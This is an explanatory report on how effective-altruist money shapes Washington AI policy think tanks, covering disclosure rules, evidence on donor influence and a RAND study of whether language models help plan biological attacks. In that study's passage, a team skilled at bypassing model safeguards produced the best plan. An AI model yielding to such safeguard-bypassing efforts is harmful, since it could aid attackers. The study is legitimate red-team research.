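On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. DataRepublican reports in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* that his post has had more than 170 million views. She describes how right-wing influencers suspected a campaign, began tracing the money behind calls for a slowdown, and kept finding effective altruists. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, was among the first groups they noticed.

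The administration took up the theme within weeks. Yáñez-Richards (2026) reported in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* that Trump called AI risk a hoax and alleged a conspiracy against data centers that helped only China. Official Defense Department accounts posted a slogan calling for Americanism instead of effective altruism. Axios reported on a White House memo that described the movement as globalist and sectarian. In June the same administration had introduced a voluntary government review of new models, so it was more hostile to the people warning about AI than to their ideas.

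Much of this criticism had little to do with think tanks. The memo accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). This refers to the movement's work on animal welfare. DataRepublican cites estimates by Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, in which 32 shrimp have the same "moral weight" as one human. She concedes that the researchers did not present these as absolute ratios of worth. Someone who finds the estimates absurd could still think RAND's advice on protecting model weights is sound.

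The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, alleged more specifically that effective altruists had planned in advance to win support for a slowdown, using the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and an open letter that 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed on July 28. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter. The Review showed that Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had been active in effective altruism for years, and that Encode had received money from groups linked to Jaan Tallinn.

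It also reported that Anthropic ranked first among contributors to Obernolte's campaign and second among contributors to Lieu's. Lists of this kind usually count donations from employees as well as from a company's political committee. The evidence shows that many of these people know one another and share funders. To show that they planned a campaign in advance, critics would need messages or plans from before the attack, since groups that had worried about such an accident for years would naturally have had a response ready. The Review also links Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, to Anthropic through a political donation, although Adler is among those in the field who have openly criticized the company.

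Several of the critics have interests of their own in AI policy, as the donors do.

| Critic | Main demand | Employer or known backers |
|---|---|---|
| Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2023 | Rules on harm AI already does | Berkeley and Brown universities |
| House Science Committee leaders, 2023 | Open grants and better research | Congress |
| Cruz, 2024 | Less regulation and an account of RAND's role | Congress |
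| Leading the Future, from 2025 | No strict regulation | Brockman and other technology donors |
| David Sacks, Trump adviser, who attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex" | Few limits on development | His own career as a technology investor |
| Shyam Sankar, who compared concern about AI safety to Marxism, 2026 | An end to the focus on AI safety | Palantir, a Pentagon software contractor, where he is chief technology officer |

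The movement's critics in government and industry have interests of their own, which helps explain why they have said little about bias or privacy, the subjects Raji had accused Open Philanthropy's network of crowding out. Those interests do not make the critics wrong, just as Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic did not make CSET's research wrong.

Effective altruists have mostly replied by defending the movement as a whole. Singer, whose work inspired it, points to GiveWell's estimate that donations to its recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and that its members could explain them better. These replies may persuade someone who thinks the movement is a cult, but they don't answer a critic who admires its malaria charities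 and objects to one couple paying for so much of Washington's AI expertise.

Leicht addresses that objection more directly. He supports spending on AI safety, but he thinks the Washington groups are few, use a narrow set of tactics and have strong incentives to protect their position. If newly rich AI employees give only to these groups, he expects suspicion and a forceful backlash. He wants donors to fund a wider range of organizations and reach candidates across the political spectrum. In 2023, when the network was much smaller, Raji made a similar complaint about its uniformity.

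## Disclosure and independence rules applied to AI safety money

Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Politico in 2023 that Open Philanthropy's influence was "all kind of hidden", although the funder and Horizon had disclosed much of it on their websites. American law requires charities to publish little about their donors, so outsiders learn about AI safety money in Washington mostly from what funders and think tanks choose to publish.

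### What charities and foundations must report

Georgetown (which includes CSET), RAND, CNAS and Horizon are all charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Charities generally file an annual return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service, covering their income, spending, pay and activities. Churches and some other bodies are exempt, and very small groups need only file a short notice, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9772, the "Foreign Funding Transparency Act"* (2026).

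A charity also gives the IRS the names of its substantial contributors, on an attachment called Schedule B, but the documents it must disclose to the public generally leave out contributors' names and addresses, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. RAND could therefore have lawfully withheld Open Philanthropy's name from the public.

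Private foundations such as Good Ventures have to disclose more. Under IRS rules, they must make their contributors' identities public, and their tax return, Form 990-PF, includes what the Hewlett Foundation calls "a complete list of grants awarded in a given year". Charities that make grants must also name each American organization to which they gave more than $5,000 in the year, according to the IRS instructions. To find out who funded a think tank, a reader therefore usually has to search the returns of every possible funder.

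Some companies automate this search. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* lists nine grants to RAND from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024, totaling $39.3 million. Open Philanthropy's records for those years show $43.5 million in AI and biosecurity gifts to RAND. The difference may be money paid later or through another route. Neither figure appears on RAND's list of funders.

Donor-advised funds make gifts harder to trace. Once a donor puts money into such a fund, the charity that runs it legally owns the money and is named as the giver on tax returns, while the person who recommended the grant does not have to be named. RAND's list for fiscal 2025 does not include Good Ventures, but it does include the National Philanthropic Trust, with a note that the gift was "recommended by Coefficient Giving". RAND did not have to add that note, and without it or an entry in the funder's own database, outsiders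 could not have connected the gift to Moskovitz and Tuna.

### What House witnesses must declare

The House's Truth in Testimony rule requires private witnesses at committee hearings to disclose some of their funding. According to a House Science Committee witness form that quotes the rule, they must list federal grants and contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing. They must include money that they or an organization they represent received in the past 36 months.

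In January 2021 the House began requiring witnesses to say whether they are a fiduciary of any organization with a financial interest in the subject of their testimony, Responsible Statecraft (2021) reported. A fiduciary, such as a company director, has a legal duty to act for another party. If Luke Muehlhauser had testified in the House about AI regulation while he sat on Anthropic's board, he would have had to declare his seat.

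The House disclosure rule for witnesses does not cover money from American foundations or individuals. A RAND witness whose research was funded entirely by such gifts must still list RAND's related federal contracts but may leave out the gifts. The rule does not apply in the Senate, so it did not cover Jeff Alstott's 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

Witnesses and committees have not always followed the disclosure rule carefully. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, by the watchdog group POGO, found that no form filed by an Atlantic Council witness disclosed a federal grant or contract, although the council's annual report listed six US government offices among its major donors. Some of those witnesses may have had nothing to declare, because the rule covers only money related to the hearing. Committees must publish the forms within a day of the testimony, but Investigative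 Reporting Workshop's *Foreign influence how we built the database of expert testimony* describes forms that were mislabeled, filed under the wrong witness or updated long afterward.

House committees could ask witnesses for more disclosure without a new law. The House readopted its previous rules, with amendments, in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*. The agency's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) explains that committees may add their own requirements if these don't conflict with the House's. The Science Committee, whose leaders complained in 2023 about secrecy among AI safety groups, could therefore ask witnesses to name their largest private donors.

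### The bills before Congress

The main pending bills on nonprofit funding deal with foreign money and would reveal almost nothing about American philanthropists. The Foreign Funding Transparency Act would require any nonprofit with at least $200,000 in annual receipts or $500,000 in assets to report the total it received from foreign nationals and separate totals for each "country of concern". Those countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Independent Sector's *House Committee Advances Nonprofit Bills in Partisan Markup*. Nonprofits would not have to name the donors.

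Independent Sector, which represents nonprofits, objects that nonprofits would have to ask every donor about citizenship and that people could use the answers to attack particular organizations. The Ways and Means Committee approved the bill in July 2026, with every Republican in favor and every Democrat opposed. The committee reported it to the House on August 27, according to Congress's record of the *Foreign Funding Transparency Act* (2026). The bill would probably need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so it is unlikely to pass without Democratic support.

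The bill would classify some AI safety money oddly. Jaan Tallinn is Estonian, so RAND would presumably have to count a gift from him as foreign. If he gave the same money through an American organization, RAND would count it as American, because the bill classifies organizations by where they were created. Gifts from Effektiv Spenden, a German charity that has given to both RAND and CNAS, would count as foreign, while the much larger gifts from Moskovitz and Tuna would not.

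The *Think Tank and Nonprofit Foreign Influence Disclosure Act* (2025) would require charities to name every foreign government or party that gave them more than $10,000 in a year and report the amount. The Treasury would list the gifts in a searchable database. The bill's sponsor, Representative Lance Gooden, has introduced it several times before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lance Gooden sponsors bill demanding transparency in think tanks*.

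According to Gooden's bill, universities already have to report foreign gifts to the Department of Education, while independent think tanks do not. CSET faces a stricter rule on foreign gifts than RAND or CNAS because it is part of Georgetown. The bill would not necessarily remove this difference, because it covers contributions and gifts, whereas many foreign governments pay RAND for research. RAND lists Qatar's research council, for instance, among the clients that commissioned projects.

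A Senate bill, the *Foreign Registration Obligations for Nonprofit Transparency Act* (2025), would treat some nonprofits that receive money from countries of concern as foreign agents. According to Inside Political Law's *Congress Weighs Foreign Agent Disclosure and Registration Bills* (2025), a draft of this kind appears to cover even trivial sums, whatever the nonprofit does with them. Such a rule could discourage a think tank from accepting a small gift from a Chinese citizen, but it would not affect Coefficient Giving's grants.

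### The rules institutions set for themselves

Think tanks voluntarily fill part of the gap, most often by publishing a list of donors, but the lists omit different things. CNAS names everyone who gives at least $250 in a year, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and groups them into bands by amount. CSIS's *Our Donors* starts at $5,000. RAND's list starts at $100,000 and gives no amounts, so readers can't distinguish a $100,000 donor from a $10 million one. CSET also groups donors into bands by amount, but its running list does not show when anyone gave.

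Some also have rules to protect their conclusions from donors. CNAS has the firmest. It accepts each gift of $250 or more in a letter that makes the gift conditional on CNAS controlling any content the money pays for. But the same policy commits CNAS to using money as its donors wish, so a donor can choose the subject of a study, though not its conclusions. CSET says it bases its research agenda on policymakers' questions and its staff's ideas, and its spokesperson said in 2023 that it had "complete and independent discretion" over projects and recommendations.

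The table covers the same five questions for each organization. The answers for CSET, RAND and CNAS come mainly from their current funding pages. The answers for Horizon are less certain because they come from its public statements, press reports and its grantmakers' tax returns rather than a written policy.

| Question | CSET | RAND | CNAS | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are donors named? | Yes, from $2,500, with two anonymous entries | Yes, from $100,000 a year | Yes, from $250 a year, with rare exceptions | Some are |
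| Are amounts given? | In bands, apparently totaled over the years | No | In yearly bands | Only in grantmakers' tax returns |
| Does each report name its funder? | Not required by its policy | Not always, if gifts paid for the work | Not required by its policy | Mostly not applicable, since fellows work for their hosts |
| May donors see drafts? | No stated rule | No stated rule, and an Open Philanthropy co-founder helped with one report | No stated rule, but CNAS keeps full control of content | No public rule known |
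| Are leaders' outside roles declared? | To managers, not the public | Reviewed internally in Matheny's case | No public register mentioned | No public rule known |

The three think tanks give their weakest answers to the last two questions. None of them states on its funding page whether a donor may read a draft. A think tank can let a donor comment on a draft and keep control of the report, because the researcher still decides what to publish. Donors may also know the subject well. Holden Karnofsky, whom RAND thanked for help with its report on model weights, had spent years thinking about AI risk. But a researcher who hopes for another grant may find it hard to ignore the person who could approve it. Think tanks could send drafts to donors only when outside critics also get them, and say so in the report.

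CSET staff must tell their managers about outside interests that overlap with their work. CSET keeps these declarations in an internal register and reviews them twice a year and whenever a new project starts. If it finds a conflict, it may take the person off the project or disclose the conflict in the report. This policy is more detailed than anything on the other bodies' funding pages, but outsiders can't see the register, so they can't tell how often CSET takes these steps. At RAND, the public could find out about Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust because the trust's membership was public, but couldn't find out what RAND's internal review had considered.

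Transparify, which rated think tanks from zero to five stars, gave five stars to those that named their donors and showed how much each had given for particular projects. Think tanks that listed donors in size bands could get four. Its 2018 comparison came before CSET opened and before Open Philanthropy's AI gifts to RAND, so it accounts for neither. Applied to current donor lists, its criteria would probably favor CNAS and CSET over RAND, which gives no amounts.

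The Quincy Institute's tracker is more recent but leaves out foundations and individuals, so a think tank could depend almost entirely on one philanthropist without this showing up in the tracker's totals. CNAS advertises its four-star Charity Navigator rating as a sign of good practice and efficient finances, but it is not a rating of donor disclosure.

### A report paid for from pooled gifts

*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, March 2026) argues that policymakers should aim above all to help society absorb and adapt to shocks from AI. It criticizes the government's "wait-and-see approach", so readers might reasonably want to know who paid for it. RAND says that its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI began the work independently and paid for it with "income from operations and gifts from RAND supporters, including philanthropic gifts", but does not name any supporter.

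RAND may not have had a single funder to name. If several donors give unrestricted money and RAND's president pays for a paper out of the combined fund, nobody can say whose money paid for it. Naming Coefficient Giving might wrongly suggest that it commissioned the paper. But because the wording is vague, readers know less about who paid for this paper than they would if a government department had commissioned it.

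RAND's list of funders includes seven sources of unrestricted gifts in fiscal 2025 and 28 sources of gifts for particular purposes. At least three of the seven run donor-advised funds, and only the National Philanthropic Trust's entry identifies who recommended the money. The list does not show which gifts supported work on AI. The paper appeared halfway through fiscal 2026, but the list, even as updated in October 2026, still covers fiscal 2025.

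The trust appears a second time, among the gifts for particular purposes, with no recommender named. That entry could be Open Philanthropy's gift for Canary, made in the last month of that fiscal year, or just as easily a gift from another of the trust's clients.

RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* carries a notice that the organization bases its findings on evidence, so they don't necessarily reflect its donors' preferences. That may well be true, but readers can't compare the findings with the donors' preferences without knowing who the donors are.

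RAND could fix most of this without tracing individual dollars. In each gift-funded report, it could name every donor who gave more than a tenth of the center's gift money over the previous year. Suppose a center raised $10 million, with $6 million from one funder, $1.5 million from another and the rest from 30 smaller donors. RAND would name the two large donors in the center's reports and state that neither had commissioned the work. The threshold is arbitrary, but any reasonable figure would show whom the center depends on.

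When a center relies heavily on one donor, readers can more easily tell who helped fund a report, even if the money was general support. In 2023, anyone who read CSET's donor list could see that Open Philanthropy had probably helped pay for almost any CSET report. This is harder to tell now because CSET has more donors and has widened its top donation band. A short funding statement in each report would therefore be more useful today than in 2023, when it would have added little.

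### A fellow paid for through an intermediary

Some of the money Horizon uses to pay for fellows in Senate offices came from Moskovitz and Tuna through Good Ventures. Good Ventures has to name Horizon on its tax return, so a reader can trace the money from Good Ventures to Horizon. The National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation also have to name Horizon, but they don't have to name the people who recommended the grants.

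Horizon could close this gap by publishing its donors and what each gave. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that Remco Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman would not say how much it had spent on fellows since the first grant, saying the number was still "in flux". Horizon refuses corporate money, which rules out a direct payment from Anthropic but not one from an Anthropic employee or investor.

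A think tank that hosts a fellow might not list the fellow's funder as a donor. Horizon fellows have worked at both RAND and CSET, but neither think tank's current donor list includes Horizon. This does not necessarily break either one's rules, because Horizon pays its fellows directly, so the host receives free labor rather than cash, and RAND lists only support worth at least $100,000 a year. CNAS counts in-kind services as contributions, so a host following its policy would presumably list Horizon as a donor.

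CNAS also discloses both the source of some of its money and the organization that passed it on. Its donor list for the year to September 2023 includes the European Union "via the German Marshall Fund" and Defense Department money that came through contractors. A senator's office could similarly describe a fellow as paid by Horizon with money partly from Good Ventures. That would meet most of David Skaggs's demand for disclosure.

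But CNAS does not always give this much detail. On the same list, it put Schwab Charitable, which runs donor-advised funds, in the top band of $500,000 or more without saying whose money it was. It also listed CSET in the $250,000 to $499,999 band. The list did not show that CSET got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, which was already in the top band under its own name.

The Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act, the House bill that comes closest to addressing this problem, would not solve it. The bill covers charities that manage money for a person or group without its own tax exemption, according to EY's *House Ways and Means Committee advances legislation on exempt-organization transparency* (2026). These charities would have to disclose who was involved, how much money changed hands and what it paid for. A grant to Horizon would not be covered because Horizon is tax-exempt. The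 bill also exempts donor-advised funds, according to Independent Sector, and attempts to trace Horizon's donors most often stop at those funds.

### Grant records and anonymous advocacy

Open Philanthropy's grants database often disclosed more than Good Ventures had to report on its tax return. It listed a purpose for each grant to CSET, RAND and CNAS, and critics used this information against the funder. But the database is voluntary, so Coefficient Giving could publish less at any time.

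Advocacy groups organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which covers "social welfare" nonprofits, can keep their donors secret much more easily. They can also spend money on politics in ways that charities can't. Since 2020 they have not had to give the IRS their donors' names, according to Proskauer's *IRS Issues Final Regulations on Nonprofit Donor Disclosure Requirements* (2020). They must still report the amount each substantial donor gave and keep the names on file in case the IRS asks. Many of the 8,387 comments on the proposed change expressed concern about anonymous money in election campaigns.

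By spring 2026, the only publicly known donor to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, was Anthropic. Anthropic had given it $20 million on condition that none of the money be used to influence federal elections. The group had also given at least $5.5 million to super PACs for election spending. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* concluded that the $5.5 million must have come from other donors, whom the group would not name. Super PACs have to disclose their donors, but these could list Public First Action instead of the original donors.

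The group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as the first AI policy issue on its website, which makes this arrangement awkward. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who appears in public records because he gave $500,000 directly to one of the group's super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is standard in Washington generally, but that does little to reassure voters who want to know who paid for an advertisement.

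The industry side is more open about its main election spending. Leading the Future names all its donors, including Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. But it also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group that, according to Transformer, almost certainly has other, undisclosed donors. Innovation Council Action, which supports the Trump administration's approach to AI, does not name its donors either. When Transformer published its article, Public First Action was passing money to super PACs, but Build American AI and Innovation Council Action were not.

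The House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 9772, Foreign Funding Transparency Act* (2026) describes the same loophole for foreigners, who may not give to political committees but can give to a nonprofit that gives to them. A companion bill would tax a nonprofit's political contribution at 100 percent if the nonprofit had accepted a foreign gift in the previous two years. Repeat offenders would pay 200 percent and could lose their tax exemption. Under both bills, Americans could still give anonymously to Public First Action or Build American AI.

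A donor who wanted to influence AI policy in secret could therefore give to an advocacy group instead of a think tank, or try to pass money to a think tank through such a group. CNAS partly blocks the second route by refusing money from 501(c)(4) groups that mainly engage in politics. CSET and RAND do not mention a similar rule on their funding pages.

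## Evidence on whether donors change what think tanks find

Better disclosure would show readers who paid for a report, but not whether the report would have been different with someone else's money. A donor and a grantee may agree because the donor chose people who already held its views (selection) or because the money changed what they wrote (influence). Researchers have measured influence fairly well in drug trials and, to some extent, in corporate philanthropy. For think tanks, they mostly have interviews and donor lists.

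### Four ways money could matter

A donor can affect a think tank's output by choosing whom to fund, setting the research questions, making researchers cautious, or getting them to change a conclusion. These leave different signs, all of which can also have innocent explanations.

| Route | What to look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to fund | Grantees who held the donor's views before the grant and still hold them | The donor picked them for their ability |
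| Setting the questions | New topics after the grant, with no change of view on old ones | Events made the topic urgent for everyone |
| Self-censorship | Subjects that grantees avoid and similar researchers elsewhere cover | The grantees weren't interested |
| Altering conclusions | A donor's edits to drafts, or recommendations that change soon after a gift | New evidence changed the researchers' minds |

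Donors are selecting when they choose grantees, and influencing when their funding leads grantees to censor themselves or change their conclusions. Setting the research questions involves both, because a donor who pays for a particular study usually also picks who does it.

Selection can mislead officials even though nobody has to write anything they don't believe. If one donor pays most of the specialists in a field, officials will hear similar advice from many sincere people and may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

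A case from dentistry looks more like an altered conclusion. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) describe how Coca-Cola's foundation unconditionally gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began calling the evidence "unclear". The timing is suspicious, but one case can't rule out that the association genuinely changed its mind.

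### Interviews about nuclear weapons policy

Of the fields researchers have studied, nuclear weapons policy is the closest to AI security, and some of the same think tanks work on both. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas checked the donors of 45 leading foreign policy think tanks, including RAND and CSIS. They found that 58 percent listed a company that helps build nuclear weapon systems and 91 percent listed a government that relies on nuclear deterrence. They report that every think tank had at least one of these two kinds of donor, although their percentages imply that 42 of the 45 did.

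Either figure is weak evidence on whether donors influence think tanks. The list of governments includes every NATO member, and a gift of any size counts. If nearly all think tanks have such a donor, having one can't explain why some are more enthusiastic about nuclear weapons than others.

The interviews are more informative. In 2020 and 2021 Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine people who worked or had worked at the think tanks in their sample, and four who had managed grants for governments, a weapons contractor and a foundation. Seven or eight of the nine analysts admitted to censoring themselves, and all nine considered self-censorship a problem in their field. One answered "all the time" when asked about avoiding topics that donors or managers would dislike.

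Direct interference seemed rarer. One researcher resigned after a director canceled a project and blamed pressure from its main funder. Another said that a government had withdrawn its funding from a think tank over critical work on deterrence, which put the think tank out of business. The contractor's grant manager hoped that recipients would think twice before contradicting the company's interests. A former foreign ministry official said that the ministry's main deterrent was "the ability to deny opportunities for funding in the future".

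Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that donors have the most influence through selection, which they call "perspective filtering". In their account, donors largely decide who gets to write, and therefore which views seem normal. An analyst who believes in nuclear deterrence may never change a word to please a donor, but might not have been hired without that belief.

Thirteen interviews can show that these things happen, but not how often. The researchers found some interviewees through others and did not claim that the group was representative. People with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk. The study has no comparison group of analysts without such donors, and the researchers say that they have made the idea plausible rather than proved it. They also take a position on the issue themselves, since their research program refuses money from nuclear stakeholders, according to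 Egeland and Pelopidas in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*.

The study is also limited as evidence about AI funding, because it covers donors with an interest in keeping nuclear weapons and leaves donors who want to abolish them to future research. Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce a danger, so it has more in common with a disarmament foundation than with a missile manufacturer. Researchers can fear losing money from either kind of donor, but the study can't show whether they are as careful around a foundation as around a ministry or a contractor.

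The interviewees also disagreed about whether having many donors helps. One thought it gave analysts more freedom, while another said the donors' conflicting interests forced analysts to water down their arguments. An analyst whose main funder could not easily withdraw found that reassuring. If that is typical, CSET's multiyear grants may have protected its researchers better than a longer list of annual donors would.

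### Stronger evidence from companies

Most other work on think tanks compares their donors with their opinions at one point in time. Freeman (2023), in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, found a "clear correlation" between arms industry funding and recommendations about the war in Ukraine, but did not try to establish causation. In a 2021 article about nuclear contractors' donations, Responsible Statecraft likewise acknowledged that the money's effect on think tanks' work was unknown. A weapons company has good reason to fund people who already favor military spending, so the correlation would exist even if the money never changed an analyst's opinion.

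Bertrand and colleagues did better by following the same donors and recipients over time. Anyone may comment on a rule proposed by a federal agency. The researchers matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with grants from large companies' foundations. Their sample included 892 companies and 11,002 nonprofits, only some of which were think tanks.

In the year after a company's foundation gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. The text of their comments was also most similar that year. The researchers compared each company and nonprofit pair with itself at other times, so a long-standing similarity between the two can't explain either result. Agencies' explanations of their final rules were closer to a company's comments when a nonprofit its foundation had recently funded also commented.

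The researchers offer two interpretations. In the "comments-for-sale" view, nonprofits change what they say in return for money. In the "facilitation" view, companies find nonprofits that already agree with them on a coming rule and help pay for the work of commenting. The researchers seem to find the second view less plausible, because it requires companies to pick the right nonprofit at the right moment, but they can't rule it out. Even if the facilitation view is correct, a regulator who doesn't know about the grant may treat the company's and the nonprofit's comments as independent.

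Most corporate charitable giving is probably not politically motivated. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* that 6.3 percent of it may be, but that was still two and a half times what companies gave through political action committees.

Medical research allows the cleanest comparison, because trials with different sponsors often compare the same drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom 2024) examines randomized trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with its rival Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs, trials reported a drug as 49 percent more effective when its maker was the sponsor than when the same drugs were compared without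 the maker's involvement.

Most of the gap came from which trials were published. When Oostrom added unpublished trials, the gap shrank, and she found no sign that sponsors had designed their trials to favor their own drugs. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which makes it harder to leave a disappointing result unpublished. A wider review, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely as others to reach conclusions favorable to the product, though it rated that evidence as low quality.

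Drug companies want to sell the products they test, so the 49 percent figure should not be applied to philanthropists and think tanks. But the same mechanism could operate at a think tank, which could publish only accurate reports and still mislead readers by dropping projects that disappointed its donors. Outsiders would find this hard to notice, because think tanks have no equivalent of a clinical trial register.

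### Selection and influence in the AI grants

Selection is the best-documented route in Open Philanthropy's case, because it wrote that it valued shared concerns in CSET's founding director and its first fellows. Alstott was also working on technology risks before he joined RAND. Selection can explain why such people warned Congress about advanced AI, even if no donor pressured them.

Open Philanthropy also helped choose the questions that think tanks studied. It specified the subject of its planning grants to CSIS and a Stanford center in advance, and its gifts to RAND paid for research that no government client had requested. But it was not the only cause. Some of this work would have happened anyway, especially after ChatGPT made AI a subject that no security think tank could ignore, and many grantees chose misuse topics that suited their existing expertise.

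Nobody can judge self-censorship from published reports alone, but the conditions that encourage it differed between think tanks. Egeland and Pelopidas suggest looking at the funder's share of the budget, the availability of other money, the length of the grant, and how easily the funder can revoke it. By these measures, CSET's staff were dependent but fairly secure, because their one large donor had committed several years of funding. Staff at RAND's donor-funded AI center were less secure, because Open Philanthropy made its gifts a few months at a time.

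There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy asked a grantee to alter a conclusion. That is only mildly reassuring, because drafts and emails are usually private. Outsiders know about the Emirates' payment to CNAS for a study of drone exports only because the Intercept reported the correspondence.

### RAND's experiment on biological attacks

In January 2024 RAND published a result that seemed to go against its donors' fears. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, helped people plan a biological weapons attack. Four months earlier Alstott, who oversaw the group of projects that included the experiment, had told senators that existing models could already help terrorists with such attacks.

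The researchers wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. They assigned 12 teams of three people to the scenarios, three teams to each. In each scenario, one team could use only the internet, and the other two could also use one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with no more than 80 hours of work per member.

Eight experts, two of them from RAND, then judged the plans. Four scored biological feasibility and four scored operational feasibility, both from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). To measure viability, the researchers multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root, so a plan needed both kinds of feasibility to do well. Scores of 5 and 1, for example, give √(5 × 1) ≈ 2.2, whereas two scores of 3 give 3.

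| Access | Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Internet and either model | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

Teams with a model did slightly worse on average, but a gap at least this large would appear about 64 percent of the time even if the models made no difference (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough for an attacker to use. Members of several teams complained that model A refused their questions, and some using model B spent time checking its answers.

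Three extra teams worked on one of the scenarios with a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans scored lowest and third lowest of all 15. The third team was skilled at bypassing models' safeguards, and its plan scored highest. Its members credited their reading of scientific papers rather than the model. The comparison is rough because only four experts scored that plan, and it did not go through the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores.

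With so few teams, the experiment could have missed a real effect. Mouton and colleagues thought they could have detected a difference of about one point. Their reported statistics are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. They also did not test models without safeguards, or whether a team could carry out its plan in a laboratory.

RAND's researchers tested models from the summer of 2023 and warned that later ones might be more useful to an attacker. AI has improved so much since then that the result can't be used to judge the risk in 2026, but it is still useful evidence of how RAND treated an inconvenient finding.

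RAND publicized the experiment in its newsletter that month, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). An effective altruist also shared it in a forum post, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of...*, to "boost this negative result", having probably passed on earlier claims about the danger.

### What an unwelcome finding proves

The experiment shows that RAND doesn't publish only what its AI donors want to hear. But readers can't be sure that it contradicted its own funders, because Mouton and colleagues say the money came from "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations", without naming a donor. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $30 million for AI and biosecurity in 2023, so it may well have paid for some of the work.

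Even if it did, the funder may not have minded the result much. A funder trying to reduce catastrophic risk benefits from learning that one danger is smaller than it feared, because it can spend the money elsewhere, whereas a drug company loses sales when its product fails a trial. The report also recommended more research and continued monitoring of new models, which a worried donor would have supported.

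One finding is also weak evidence about a wider pattern. Two of Wyeth's 14 trials did not find Effexor more effective, but Oostrom found a large sponsorship effect across the many trials she examined. To judge RAND the same way, outsiders would need to know about the gift-funded projects that it started and never published. The experiment can't show whether donors chose its research question. Mouton and colleagues thank Matheny for emphasizing the importance of research on AI and biological risks, and he controlled Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND.

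Other disagreements with the funder are milder. Paul Scharre described the risks in Biden's executive order as "somewhat speculative", the Horizon fellows wrote essays against apocalyptic predictions, and RAND helped commission an essay on how speeding up AGI might make the world more stable. These cases suggest that grantees had some room to disagree, though there are far more examples of agreement.

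Open Philanthropy has expressed a range of opinions, which makes it hard to identify think tank findings that contradict its views. For example, a RAND paper against an all-out race could be read as agreeing with the funder's 2019 warning about arms races or as conflicting with its 2025 support for keeping a democratic lead.

Decisions to stop funding may be more revealing than occasional dissent. Good Ventures gave the right-of-center Foundation for American Innovation a final grant in 2024 without saying why it was ending its support. The group's conclusions may have had nothing to do with the decision. But other grantees could infer that they did, so a donor can encourage self-censorship without meaning to.

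### A test that researchers could run

Researchers could test for influence by comparing people who received AI grants with similar people who did not, for several years before and after each grant. The best comparison group would be applicants who narrowly missed getting a grant, because they wanted to do similar work and the funder thought nearly as well of them. Coefficient Giving could identify some of them from its requests for proposals, and Jaan Tallinn's grant process could supply others.

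People who didn't know who had received a grant would then sort the publications by topic, framing and recommendation. Suppose 20 percent of each group's papers dealt with AI accidents before the grants. If the share later rose to 50 percent among grantees and 30 percent among the others, the grants would be associated with an increase of 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. Subtracting the change in the unfunded group would remove the effect of events that influenced both groups, such as the release of ChatGPT.

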